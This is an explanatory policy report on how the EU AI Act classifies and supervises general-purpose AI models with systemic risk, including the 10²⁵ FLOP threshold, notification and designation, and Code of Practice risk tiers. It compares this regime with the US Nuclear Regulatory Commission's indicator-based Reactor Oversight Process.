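# Graded Oversight in the EU AI Act's Rules for General-Purpose Models with Systemic Risk

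## The EU rules for general-purpose AI models and who enforces them

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages. Most of its articles concern AI systems, meaning finished tools such as software that ranks job applicants, and national authorities supervise most of these systems. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI models, the large models on which companies build many different tools. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these models through a department called the AI Office. Every company that puts such a model on the EU market has some duties, and companies whose models rank among the most capable have more. The Act calls these most capable models general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (systemic-risk models for short).

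A supervisor can publish measurable thresholds in advance and increase its scrutiny of a company in a predetermined way when a measurement crosses one. This is called indicator-triggered escalation, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission relies largely on it to oversee operating reactors. A supervisor can also let its officials decide case by case, using whatever information they have. How much does the EU regime rely on each approach?

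The Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of computer arithmetic). Once a model is in that class, oversight seems to depend more on judgement. According to the legal publisher Mondaq (2026), the AI Office "may escalate" from demanding documents to testing a model itself, then to requiring corrective measures and, in serious cases, limiting the model's availability. A Commission official quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* said the office intends to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with companies while it monitors the market. However, companies also write thresholds for their own models under a voluntary Code of Practice.

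### What the law means by model, provider and systemic risk

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the online edition of the text, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different downstream products. Because "significant" and "competently" are imprecise, the Commission's guidance adds an indicative threshold of 10²³ FLOP of training compute, together with a condition on the kind of output the model produces. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains this guidance. Exceptions are possible in both directions, so these criteria alone do not settle a model's status.

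EU law distinguishes an AI model, such as a language model, from the AI system built around it, such as a chat assistant that customers open in a browser. Often one company makes both and has duties for each, possibly towards different authorities. A company that builds a system on a model, its own or somebody else's, is a downstream provider. These companies are a large part of the reason for regulating models. The Commission explains in the *General FAQ* that they need a good understanding of the underlying model, both to build on it and to meet their own obligations.

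The provider of a model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. "Placing on the market" means first supplying the model in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Under Article 2, the Act applies equally to providers based inside and outside the EU, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

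The duties apply only once a model is placed on the market, so models that a laboratory uses only for research, development or prototyping before any release fall outside the definition. On the Commission's reading, however, a model can count as on the market when its maker uses it in internal processes that are essential to a service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. *Recital 97*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", but then repeats the exemption for research before release. It therefore seems unsettled whether the obligations cover a very capable model that a company has used for months on its own engineering work but not yet sold. The word "always" suggests that they do, but the research exemption could still apply, and recitals guide interpretation without being binding.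 This is awkward because a model may well be used only internally in its first months.

A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission's test is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative sign is that the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the modifier cannot know or estimate its compute, the cutoff is a third of the 10²⁵ FLOP systemic-risk threshold, or roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

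The Act defines systemic risk in terms of "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". A systemic risk is a risk specific to such capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale along the value chain, from the provider through downstream companies to their users. The impact may come from the model's reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. So for a model at the frontier, a very large user base might be enough to meet the definition, without any finding that the model is dangerous.

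This standard changes as the field advances, so capabilities that put a model among the most advanced in one year may be ordinary two years later. Article 3 sets no fixed level of skill at, for example, finding software vulnerabilities. The Act also sets no numerical threshold for risk, which it defines as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The Brussels Times (2026) reported at the start of enforcement that the harms the Commission has in mind in practice are cyber offence, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents.

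### Two layers of duty

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, has four main duties. A provider must:

- write technical documentation of the model, covering how it was trained and tested and how it performed, keep it current, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
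- give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations, with protection for trade secrets;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rightsholders' opt-outs;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers must also cooperate with the Commission and the national authorities. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights, architecture and usage information public, are exempt from the two documentation duties at the top of the list. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

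Article 55 adds four duties for systemic-risk models, on top of Article 53 and of Article 54, under which providers from outside the EU appoint a representative inside it. The law firms activeMind.legal and Mishcon de Reya, the latter in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, reproduce the wording. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm;
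- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- track and document serious incidents, and report them and possible remedies "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities;
- give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity.

On the last of these, Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115* extends the protection, "if appropriate", across the model's whole life.

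Article 55 defines its duties with the terms "state of the art", "possible", "undue" and "adequate". Somebody has to apply each of these to the facts, and none comes with a numerical value. The provider of a model just inside the systemic-risk class also owes the same four duties as the provider of a model far above the entry line, because Article 55 has no higher bands with heavier duties. Any grading within the class therefore has to come from the tiers that companies define for themselves under the Code of Practice, or from the AI Office's choices about whom to pursue and how hard.

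Proving compliance also depends partly on assessment. Until a harmonised standard (an official European technical standard) exists, providers may rely on a code of practice. Unlike following a harmonised standard, following a code does not give them a legal presumption of compliance. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the agreed text of this year's amendments to the Act, states that codes have "limited legal effect". A provider that follows neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

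Article 53 lets the Commission adopt detailed methods for measuring and calculating certain items in the technical documentation, so that figures from different companies are comparable and verifiable. Any indicator scheme would need such figures, but Article 53 does not provide for any regulatory response based on their values.

### When the rules took effect

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, Chapter V, which contains the duties just described, has applied since 2 August 2025. Article 101, on fines for model providers, and the Commission's investigative powers did not apply until the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) says the Commission became formally entitled on that day to investigate providers and enforce their obligations. For a year, companies therefore had binding duties that the Commission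 could not enforce. The Commission had been open about this. Stieffatre's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reported at the outset that it could impose penalties only from August 2026.

Under Article 111, a provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. The cut-off applies to each model separately, so a model released in July 2025 has until 2027, while one the same provider released in September 2025 had to comply from its release.

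The EU amended the Act days before the enforcement powers began. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems built on a model from the same corporate group (with exceptions such as critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the courts) and of systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. It also entitled the office to adequate resources. It did not change the duties in Articles 53 and 55, the Commission's exclusive competence over the models themselves, or the dates on which both took effect.

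### Who does what

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive competence over providers of general-purpose models. The AI Office does this work, but it is part of the Commission, not an independent agency. Article 3 defines it as a function of the Commission and treats any reference to it as a reference to the Commission. Its staff test models and write requests, but the Commission, whose members are politicians, decides whether to issue a fine or order a model withdrawn. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists the enforcement powers over models as requesting technical documentation, running evaluations, demanding corrective steps and issuing fines.

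The rules rely on the AI Office's judgement, but the office may not have enough staff to exercise it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the projected staffing and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus addresses this with its clause on adequate resources, but the clause sets no headcount and is expressly without prejudice to the EU's budget procedure.

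The AI Board, made up of representatives of the member states, has an advisory role in supervising models. For instance, the Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when it judges whether a code of practice covers Articles 53 and 55. The two bodies also monitor together whether the codes are achieving their aims.

The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent AI experts, provides scientific advice. The Brussels Times reported that the panel had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began. The panel can send the AI Office a formal warning about a model, known as a qualified alert. Member states may also call on its experts, and may have to pay for them. The AI Office has also appointed a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford.

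National authorities supervise most AI systems but have a limited role in overseeing general-purpose models. They can ask for a model provider's technical documentation and may receive its incident reports. The European Commission's *Article 75* also lets them send the AI Office a reasoned request when they cannot finish investigating a high-risk system (one in a sensitive use such as recruitment) because the model's provider will not release information. The office must then pass on whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

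The Omnibus added a second procedure for systems that the AI Office now supervises alone. A national authority with well-founded suspicions can ask the office to take up the case. The office then has four months to reply that it intends to use its powers or to give its reasons for not using them. The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces the rules for systems that EU institutions use.

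## How American reactor regulation ties inspection to indicators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's commercial nuclear power plants and inspects them while they run. Since 1 April 2000 it has inspected them under the Reactor Oversight Process, in which measured results largely decide how much attention a plant gets beyond routine inspection. This process replaced an older system of assessments that had a reputation for being inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026).

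### Cornerstones and indicators

The NRC divides safe operation into seven "cornerstones":

- initiating events: preventing upsets that would put safety systems to the test;
- mitigating systems: keeping the equipment that responds to an accident in working order;
- barrier integrity: maintaining the fuel cladding, coolant system and containment that hold radioactive material in;
- emergency preparedness;
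- radiation safety for workers;
- radiation safety for the public;
- physical protection against sabotage and intruders.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses performance indicators to track parts of plant safety, including the rate of unplanned scrams (sudden reactor shutdowns) and the results of emergency drills. The company licensed to run the plant sends the data about 21 days after each quarter ends. The NRC shows 17 indicators on its public summary page and regularly inspects plants to verify the figures.

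Up to three thresholds divide each indicator into coloured bands: Green, White, Yellow and Red. Green calls for no extra oversight, crossing into White may bring some, crossing into Yellow brings specific NRC actions, and the NRC treats Red as an unacceptable loss of safety margin. Some indicators have no Yellow or Red band because the NRC could not tie them directly to risk. The indicator for scrams with complications has only one threshold, which identifies plants that are outliers by industry norms. Being an outlier is weaker evidence of danger than a risk calculation.

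### How inspectors' findings get their colours

Every plant receives baseline inspections, whatever its indicator results, aimed at the areas that the indicators miss or only partly cover. At least two resident inspectors work at each site. When inspectors find that a licensee has fallen short, NRC staff rate the finding using the same four colours as the indicators. The NRC intends a White finding and a White indicator to have a similar meaning and to lead it to consider a similar range of actions.

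For findings about reactor safety, staff mostly estimate how much the failing raised the core-damage frequency, the chance per year of operation that an accident damages the reactor's fuel.

| Colour | Increase in core-damage frequency, per reactor-year | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | below 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) | very low |
| White | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | low |
| Yellow | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | moderate |
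| Red | above 10⁻⁴ (one in ten thousand) | high |

Suppose a broken pump raises a reactor's core-damage frequency from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ a year while it is out of action, and nobody notices for 30 days. Averaged over the year, the increase is 9 × 10⁻⁵ × 30/365, or about 7.4 × 10⁻⁶, so the finding is White. If the fault lasted 60 days, the increase would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ and the finding would be Yellow.

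These figures depend on a probabilistic model of the plant and its assumptions. A licensee can appeal the rating, but the finding counts in the meantime. Core-damage estimates are also of little use for judging findings about guards, drills or radiation doses, so the NRC relies more on fixed decision rules there.

The scheme relies heavily on findings to detect trouble. NRC staff reviewed the 84 findings above Green from 2015 to 2024 for the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025). About 65% came from failures that became obvious on their own, inspections in response to events, follow-up of licensees' event reports, or resident inspectors' samples of how plants handle problems. The other 35% came from NRC inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety.

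### From colours to a response

The NRC combines indicators and findings in a table called the Action Matrix. The version below comes from the manual chapter *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, which the NRC reissued on 14 May 2026.

| Column | What puts a plant there | Inspection beyond the baseline | Who meets the licensee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee Response | Only Green results, or White findings that the licensee identified itself | None | No special meeting |
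| 2. Regulatory Response | One or more other White results | Procedure 95001: review of the licensee's analysis of causes | Branch chief or division director |
| 3. Degraded Performance | One Yellow result | Procedure 95002: the same review, plus the NRC's own check of how far the problem extends | Head of the NRC region |
| 4. Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone | Two or more Yellow results, or one Red | Procedure 95003: a broad review that includes safety culture | The NRC's top staff official, and normally the five commissioners within six months |
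| 5. Unacceptable Performance | The NRC's judgement that it lacks reasonable assurance of safe operation | Special oversight of a plant in shutdown | The top staff official and the commissioners |

The NRC (2017) has described its action decisions as "triggered directly from the threshold assessments", which is a fair description of Columns 1 to 3. In those columns, the colours determine which inspection takes place and how senior the official is. In Column 4, the licensee must also write an improvement plan, and the NRC must send a letter recording the licensee's commitments. Officials should consider stronger measures, such as a formal demand for information or a shutdown order, but these are optional.

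Even in this scheme, the heaviest sanction depends on judgement. Officials order a shutdown once they decide that a plant's performance is unacceptable, which places it in Column 5. No combination of colours puts a plant there. The grounds include repeated serious violations, a loss of confidence that the licensee can run the plant as designed, and managers who keep failing to fix known problems. Officials expect a plant to pass through Column 4 first, but the manual does not require it. Wilful violations, obstruction of the regulator and violations with actual safety consequences also go through a separate enforcement policy, although any underlying failing still gets a colour.

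NRC managers can deviate from the table to make the response stricter or milder. A regional office requests the deviation in writing and gives its reasons, and the Executive Director for Operations, the NRC's top staff official, decides. The NRC then informs the commissioners and publishes the memo. The NRC counts 23 deviations since 2000. One of them, in February 2015, put the Monticello plant in Column 2 when its results would have placed it in Column 4. Under the current manual, a deviation should change only the NRC's response, and the plant's results should still determine its column.

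Escalation does not guarantee that a company will listen. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), an advocacy group, reviewed the scheme's first decade and described one such case. When indicators and findings first showed a decline at its plant, Arizona Public Service blamed isolated occurrences and statistical anomalies. Extra inspection in Column 2 then found several more such occurrences, but the company replaced senior management only as the plant's reactors dropped into Columns 3 and 4. This is one case, but it suggests that the first step up is useful partly because it sends in more inspectors, who find problems that the indicators had not shown.

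### A plant that crosses the White threshold

The scram indicator is the number of unplanned scrams over the previous four quarters per 7,000 hours (about 80% of a year) in which the reactor was critical, meaning that it sustained a chain reaction. The indicator turns White above 3.0, Yellow above 6.0 and Red above 25. Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission uses the same measure, so its *The Thresholds of Performance Indicator* lists the same values.

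A reactor with three unplanned scrams and 6,500 critical hours in the four quarters to 30 June has a rate of 3 × 7,000 / 6,500 = 3.23, which is White. With 8,000 critical hours, the same three scrams would give 2.63, which is Green. At 6,500 hours, six scrams would move the indicator to Yellow and 24 would move it to Red, so this indicator alone will rarely push a plant beyond Column 2.

The licensee submits the figure around 21 July. The NRC's regional office reviews it within seven weeks of the end of the quarter and normally sends a letter within another two weeks. The plant is now in Column 2, effective 1 April, the first day of the quarter. The licensee has to find and correct the causes of the scrams.

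By 30 September the oldest scram has dropped out of the four-quarter window. Two scrams in 6,700 hours give a rate of 2.09, which is Green again, but the plant stays in Column 2. The NRC opens a substitute White finding that keeps it there until inspectors have carried out procedure 95001. If they finish on 12 November and are satisfied, the NRC issues its report and letter, and the plant's return to Column 1 takes effect from 12 November. If they are not satisfied, the finding stays open and the inspectors return. A Yellow finding in the meantime would move the plant to Column 3, where it would have to pass the tougher 95002 inspection even if it had already passed 95001.

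The NRC moved the Callaway plant in Missouri to Column 2 in early 2021, after three unplanned scrams in the last three quarters of 2020 and fewer critical hours than normal, according to the engineering news site GlobalSpec. Of the 93 US reactors operating at the time, 91 were in Column 1.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The scheme has recently become more lenient. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to find efficiencies in its inspections, and an executive order of May 2025 directed it to reduce "unnecessary burdens" in the Reactor Oversight Process.

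The most important change for escalation concerns White results. Two in one cornerstone were enough to put a plant in Column 3 until a December 2015 revision raised the number to three. In January 2026, in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners decided that White results would no longer add up to a Column 3 placement, however many there were. They also decided that a White finding would not count at all if the licensee had identified the problem itself, although inspectors would still check the fix. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) shows that three of the five commissioners approved the staff's package only in part.

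The staff argued that each White result represents a small risk and deserves a proportionate response, and that companies will look harder for faults if finding one does not count against them. They added that no plant had reached Column 3 through accumulated White results since 2015, but this is a weaker argument because a rule that is never triggered also imposes very little burden. The staff acknowledged that the change could mask a plant's decline and leave it in Column 2 for too long. Their paper also cites an internal review, which found that plants with many findings that shared a common cause, such as human error, were at least twice as likely as others to leave Column 1 within a year. The review did not test White results specifically, but it is evidence that an accumulation of small problems can predict larger ones.

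On 25 March 2026 the commissioners also approved a smaller baseline inspection programme, in a second NRC memo titled *Staff Requirements* (2026). The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the total cut in baseline hours at 38%, counting measures from 2025 and the plans for security. A typical two-unit site would go from 2,012 hours a year to roughly 1,250. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, calls the revisions the most substantial since 2000 and puts the cut in security inspection at 50%. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the NRC will also stop leading mock attacks on plants by 2028 and will instead observe drills run by licensees.

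The NRC justifies this with the industry's record. The yearly rate of scrams since 2020 has been about half that of the scheme's first five years, despite a slight recent rise, and the number of events that staff class as possible precursors of a serious accident has fallen by about 60%. The average number of findings above Green per year has been about 70% lower since 2015 than from 2000 to 2014, but this is weaker evidence because part of the drop came from the NRC's revision of its security thresholds.

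The NRC staff had also planned to overhaul the indicators first, then cut inspections only where the new indicators gave enough coverage. They dropped this plan after industry representatives said the agency already had access to the plant data it needed, and they now review indicators one at a time. The scheme therefore has far fewer inspection hours and much the same indicators as before. If fewer hours produce fewer findings, plants could stay in Column 1 without being any safer. The commissioners have ordered a review of the cumulative effects, due within 24 months of the final rules under the executive order, and staff may expand inspections again if safety declines.

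### Five features of indicator-triggered escalation

Even after these changes, the scheme has five features that another regime, including the EU's, may have or lack:

1. Common measures: every company calculates the same indicators in the same way, so that the regulator can compare results.
2. Published thresholds: the regulator announces in advance the values at which a result moves into a worse band.
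3. Regular reporting: the figures arrive on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong.
4. A preset response: each band leads to a known inspection and a known level of official, and any departure needs a written reason.
5. A defined way back down: the company knows which inspection it must pass to return to routine oversight.

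## How a model is classed as posing systemic risk

The EU regime does have one published number that applies to every company in the same way: the 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute above which the Act presumes systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the version of 27 July 2026, sets out two ways into that class:

- the model has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks";
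- the Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, using criteria listed in Annex XIII.

The 10²⁵ figure stands in for the capabilities in the first route. The Commission can add benchmarks through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that it adopts itself, but the text of July 2026 still contains none. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), until the Commission adds benchmarks, only the compute threshold and a related test for modified models oblige a provider to notify it.

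Article 52 requires providers to notify the Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities, however little compute went into it, and the extra duties start as soon as a model has those capabilities. On the Commission's reading, the provider of a very efficient model could have those duties without having to notify the Commission. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

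### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. Under the Act's preamble, this includes operations from all activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as fine-tuning after the main training run. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to estimate it in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's research centre.

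One starts from the hardware: multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, by the share of that speed actually achieved, and by the training time. The other starts from the model:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) in use at each step, and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For each token, computing a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four.

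Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 7% more. When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the two methods can differ by a factor of two, which matters only for models near the threshold.

Computation is harder to count for some training methods. A developer may use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, for example, and someone has to decide whether the first model's computation belongs in the second model's total. Erben and colleagues warn that any definition of what counts gives companies a reason to design training around it.

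### Notification and rebuttal

Companies allocate compute well before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run starts. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. The notification should state the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking its compute, because the Commission treats the provider's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle.

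The notification can therefore arrive before the model exists. Erben and colleagues think developers know they will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run, but point out that this early information may not help much in assessing risk.

The provider can attach arguments that its model should "exceptionally" stay out of the class. It might use benchmark results or forecasts to argue that the model will not match the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the European Commission will assess whether the evidence manifestly calls the presumption into question. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, so a model barely over that threshold has a better chance. The provider could instead concede that the model has high-impact capabilities and argue that its specific characteristics keep it from posing systemic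 risks. The Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for this argument, since in its view they reduce a risk that the model still poses.

Submitting arguments does not suspend the provider's duties. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

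### Three models around the threshold

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, has estimated the training compute of many models. Three of them show how the threshold works.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 72B | Alibaba | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.79 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 46 |

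If each figure were the planned compute for a new training run, the first developer would not have to notify the Commission, but another 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 27% more training, would take its model to the threshold. Outsiders could also easily misjudge this model's compute. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores, its estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the true figure and above the threshold.

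The second developer would have to notify, but would have a reasonable case for rebuttal if its forecast scores trailed those of the leading models. Epoch AI's figure for Mistral Large is uncertain because Epoch AI derived it from the reported cost of training and a cloud company's prices. For Grok-3, no plausible estimation error would change the result. xAI released it in February 2025, and it was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so it would have been hard to argue that it was not among the most advanced models.

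### Modified models

CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* notes that a company that modifies someone else's model can also take on the systemic-risk duties if it passes the Commission's cutoff, a third of the original model's training compute. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the company must notify the Commission, as the original provider did.

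The threshold is relative, so it rises with the size of the original model. It would be about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Mistral Large and about 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Grok-3. With Grok-3, a company could use ten times the compute that puts a new model in the systemic-risk class and still stay below the threshold.

Modifications that use well under a third of the original model's compute can also matter. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by further training its earlier model V3. According to Erben and colleagues, that stage used about 20% of R1's total compute, or about 25% of the compute used for V3. Since DeepSeek trained both, the Commission would treat them as one model. If another company had done the same work on V3, it would have stayed under the one-third mark. The mark is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that such a change was significant.

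### Designation by the Commission

The second route into the class needs no compute figure. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for it to consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the compute used for training;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
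- benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market;
- the number of registered end-users.

Reach is the only criterion in the annex with a numerical threshold. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the market when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Meeting this threshold satisfies one criterion but does not settle the classification. The Act's preamble, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, calls for "an overall assessment", and the annex does not weight the criteria or set a minimum score.

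In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another outside study for the research centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue that the Commission could take a model's reach into account when deciding whether to designate it. This might allow it to designate a model that is popular but not especially capable. They are mainly concerned with bias: a slight political slant in a chat assistant matters little for one user but could shift public debate across millions. They think such harms are less severe than those of frontier capabilities, but almost certainly happening already. The legal position is less clear than they suggest. Article 51 refers to an equivalent "impact", which supports their argument, but Article 3 defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities.

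A provider whose model is designated must meet the extra duties from the day the Commission informs it. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it. In that case the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider may face a fine.

A provider whose model the Commission designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment once six months have passed since the decision, if it gives new reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again. Article 52 has no equivalent procedure for a model that was classified because it met the compute threshold and is no longer among the most advanced. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets.

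### How many models, and whether to move the threshold

In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models, from about a dozen developers, that it estimated were trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more. It could not rule out that another 22 also met that threshold. The count covers models worldwide, not only those on the EU market, and leaves out variants built on the same training run. The number must be higher now. Erben and colleagues projected the total for dates up to August 2026, but their range of 25 to 2,007 models is too wide to use for planning staffing.

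A fixed threshold can end up covering models that no longer fit the Act's definition. The list includes GPT-4, for example, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which is no longer among the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described 10²⁵ as the initial threshold and added that society's adaptation to more advanced models could also change which ones are classed as posing systemic risk. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but sets no review date or formula. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in July 2026, nearly two years after the Act entered into force.

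Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year, so that the AI Office can concentrate on a manageable number of models. In Epoch AI's list, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have numerical estimates above 10²⁶, although eight models have no numerical estimate. However, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If that is right, a 10²⁶ threshold would capture about as many models in early 2027 as the current 10²⁵ threshold did in mid-2025.

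Another option is to set the threshold at a fraction of the compute used in the largest known training run, such as a tenth. With Grok-3 as the largest, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold would rise automatically as the largest runs grew, but companies would find it harder to plan, and the leading laboratories could influence the threshold through what they chose to disclose.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so more capable models can fall below any fixed threshold, and raising the threshold would make this problem worse. Neither DeepSeek-V3 nor R1 is among the 33 models Epoch AI lists above 10²⁵, and Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o3-mini, are probably below it too. Erben and colleagues report that pre-training compute strongly predicts how well a model guesses the next token but does not reliably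 predict its performance on individual tasks. Training compute also does not capture the gains some models make by computing for longer when a user asks a question. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticises the thresholds as "unidimensional" and wants a more technology-neutral approach.

The reasons for using compute to classify models are mostly practical. A provider can estimate it before training, an outsider can check it at least roughly, and it tends to single out companies with large budgets. Benchmark scores are available only after there is a model to test. Erben and colleagues conclude that compute is the best proxy available before deployment, and that it need not be perfect because the Commission can designate the models it misses.

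The Commission can designate an efficient model that falls below the compute threshold, since the Annex XIII criteria cover capability and reach as well as compute. Designation is slower in practice, however, because the Commission must first learn that the model exists, then gather evidence and justify a decision about it. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission itself. If efficient models become common at the frontier, much more of the initial work will fall to the AI Office.

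### What the threshold leaves out

The 10²⁵ threshold classes models by training compute, as a proxy for capability, and designation adds evidence about capability and use. Neither depends on how well a provider behaves. If two companies train models with the same amount of compute, and one tests and protects its model carefully while the other does neither, both models enter the class on the same terms. Safeguards do not remove a model from the class, and an accident does not move it to a higher one.

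Training compute depends on how much a developer chose to spend on a model, and later good conduct cannot reduce it. A reactor's scram indicator, by contrast, rises when the plant runs badly and falls when it runs well, so the operator can improve it. The compute threshold is therefore closer to a rule about which plants need a licence than to the Action Matrix.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, also written for the Commission's research centre, proposes combining the capability trigger with safety benchmarks, which would give some weight to a model's potential for harm as well as its capability. But safety benchmarks are still being developed, and they too would measure the model rather than how its provider runs its business.

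## Risk tiers and trigger points that companies set under the Code of Practice

Within the systemic-risk class, the only written tiers are those that companies set for themselves under the Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of systemic-risk models and has ten commitments, most of them divided into numbered measures. The experts who led its drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties.

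### The safety framework

A company that signs the chapter first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will decide whether the risks from its models are acceptable. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists the contents. They include:

- the company's systemic risk tiers, with reasons for them;
- an outline of the safeguards it would need once a model reached each tier;
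- the trigger points at which it will test a model again;
- an estimate of when it will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached;
- whether governments or other outsiders have a say in its decisions to go ahead, and how;
- who in the company is responsible for managing the risks.

The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. It gives the AI Office some warning of which company expects to reach a new risk tier, and roughly when.

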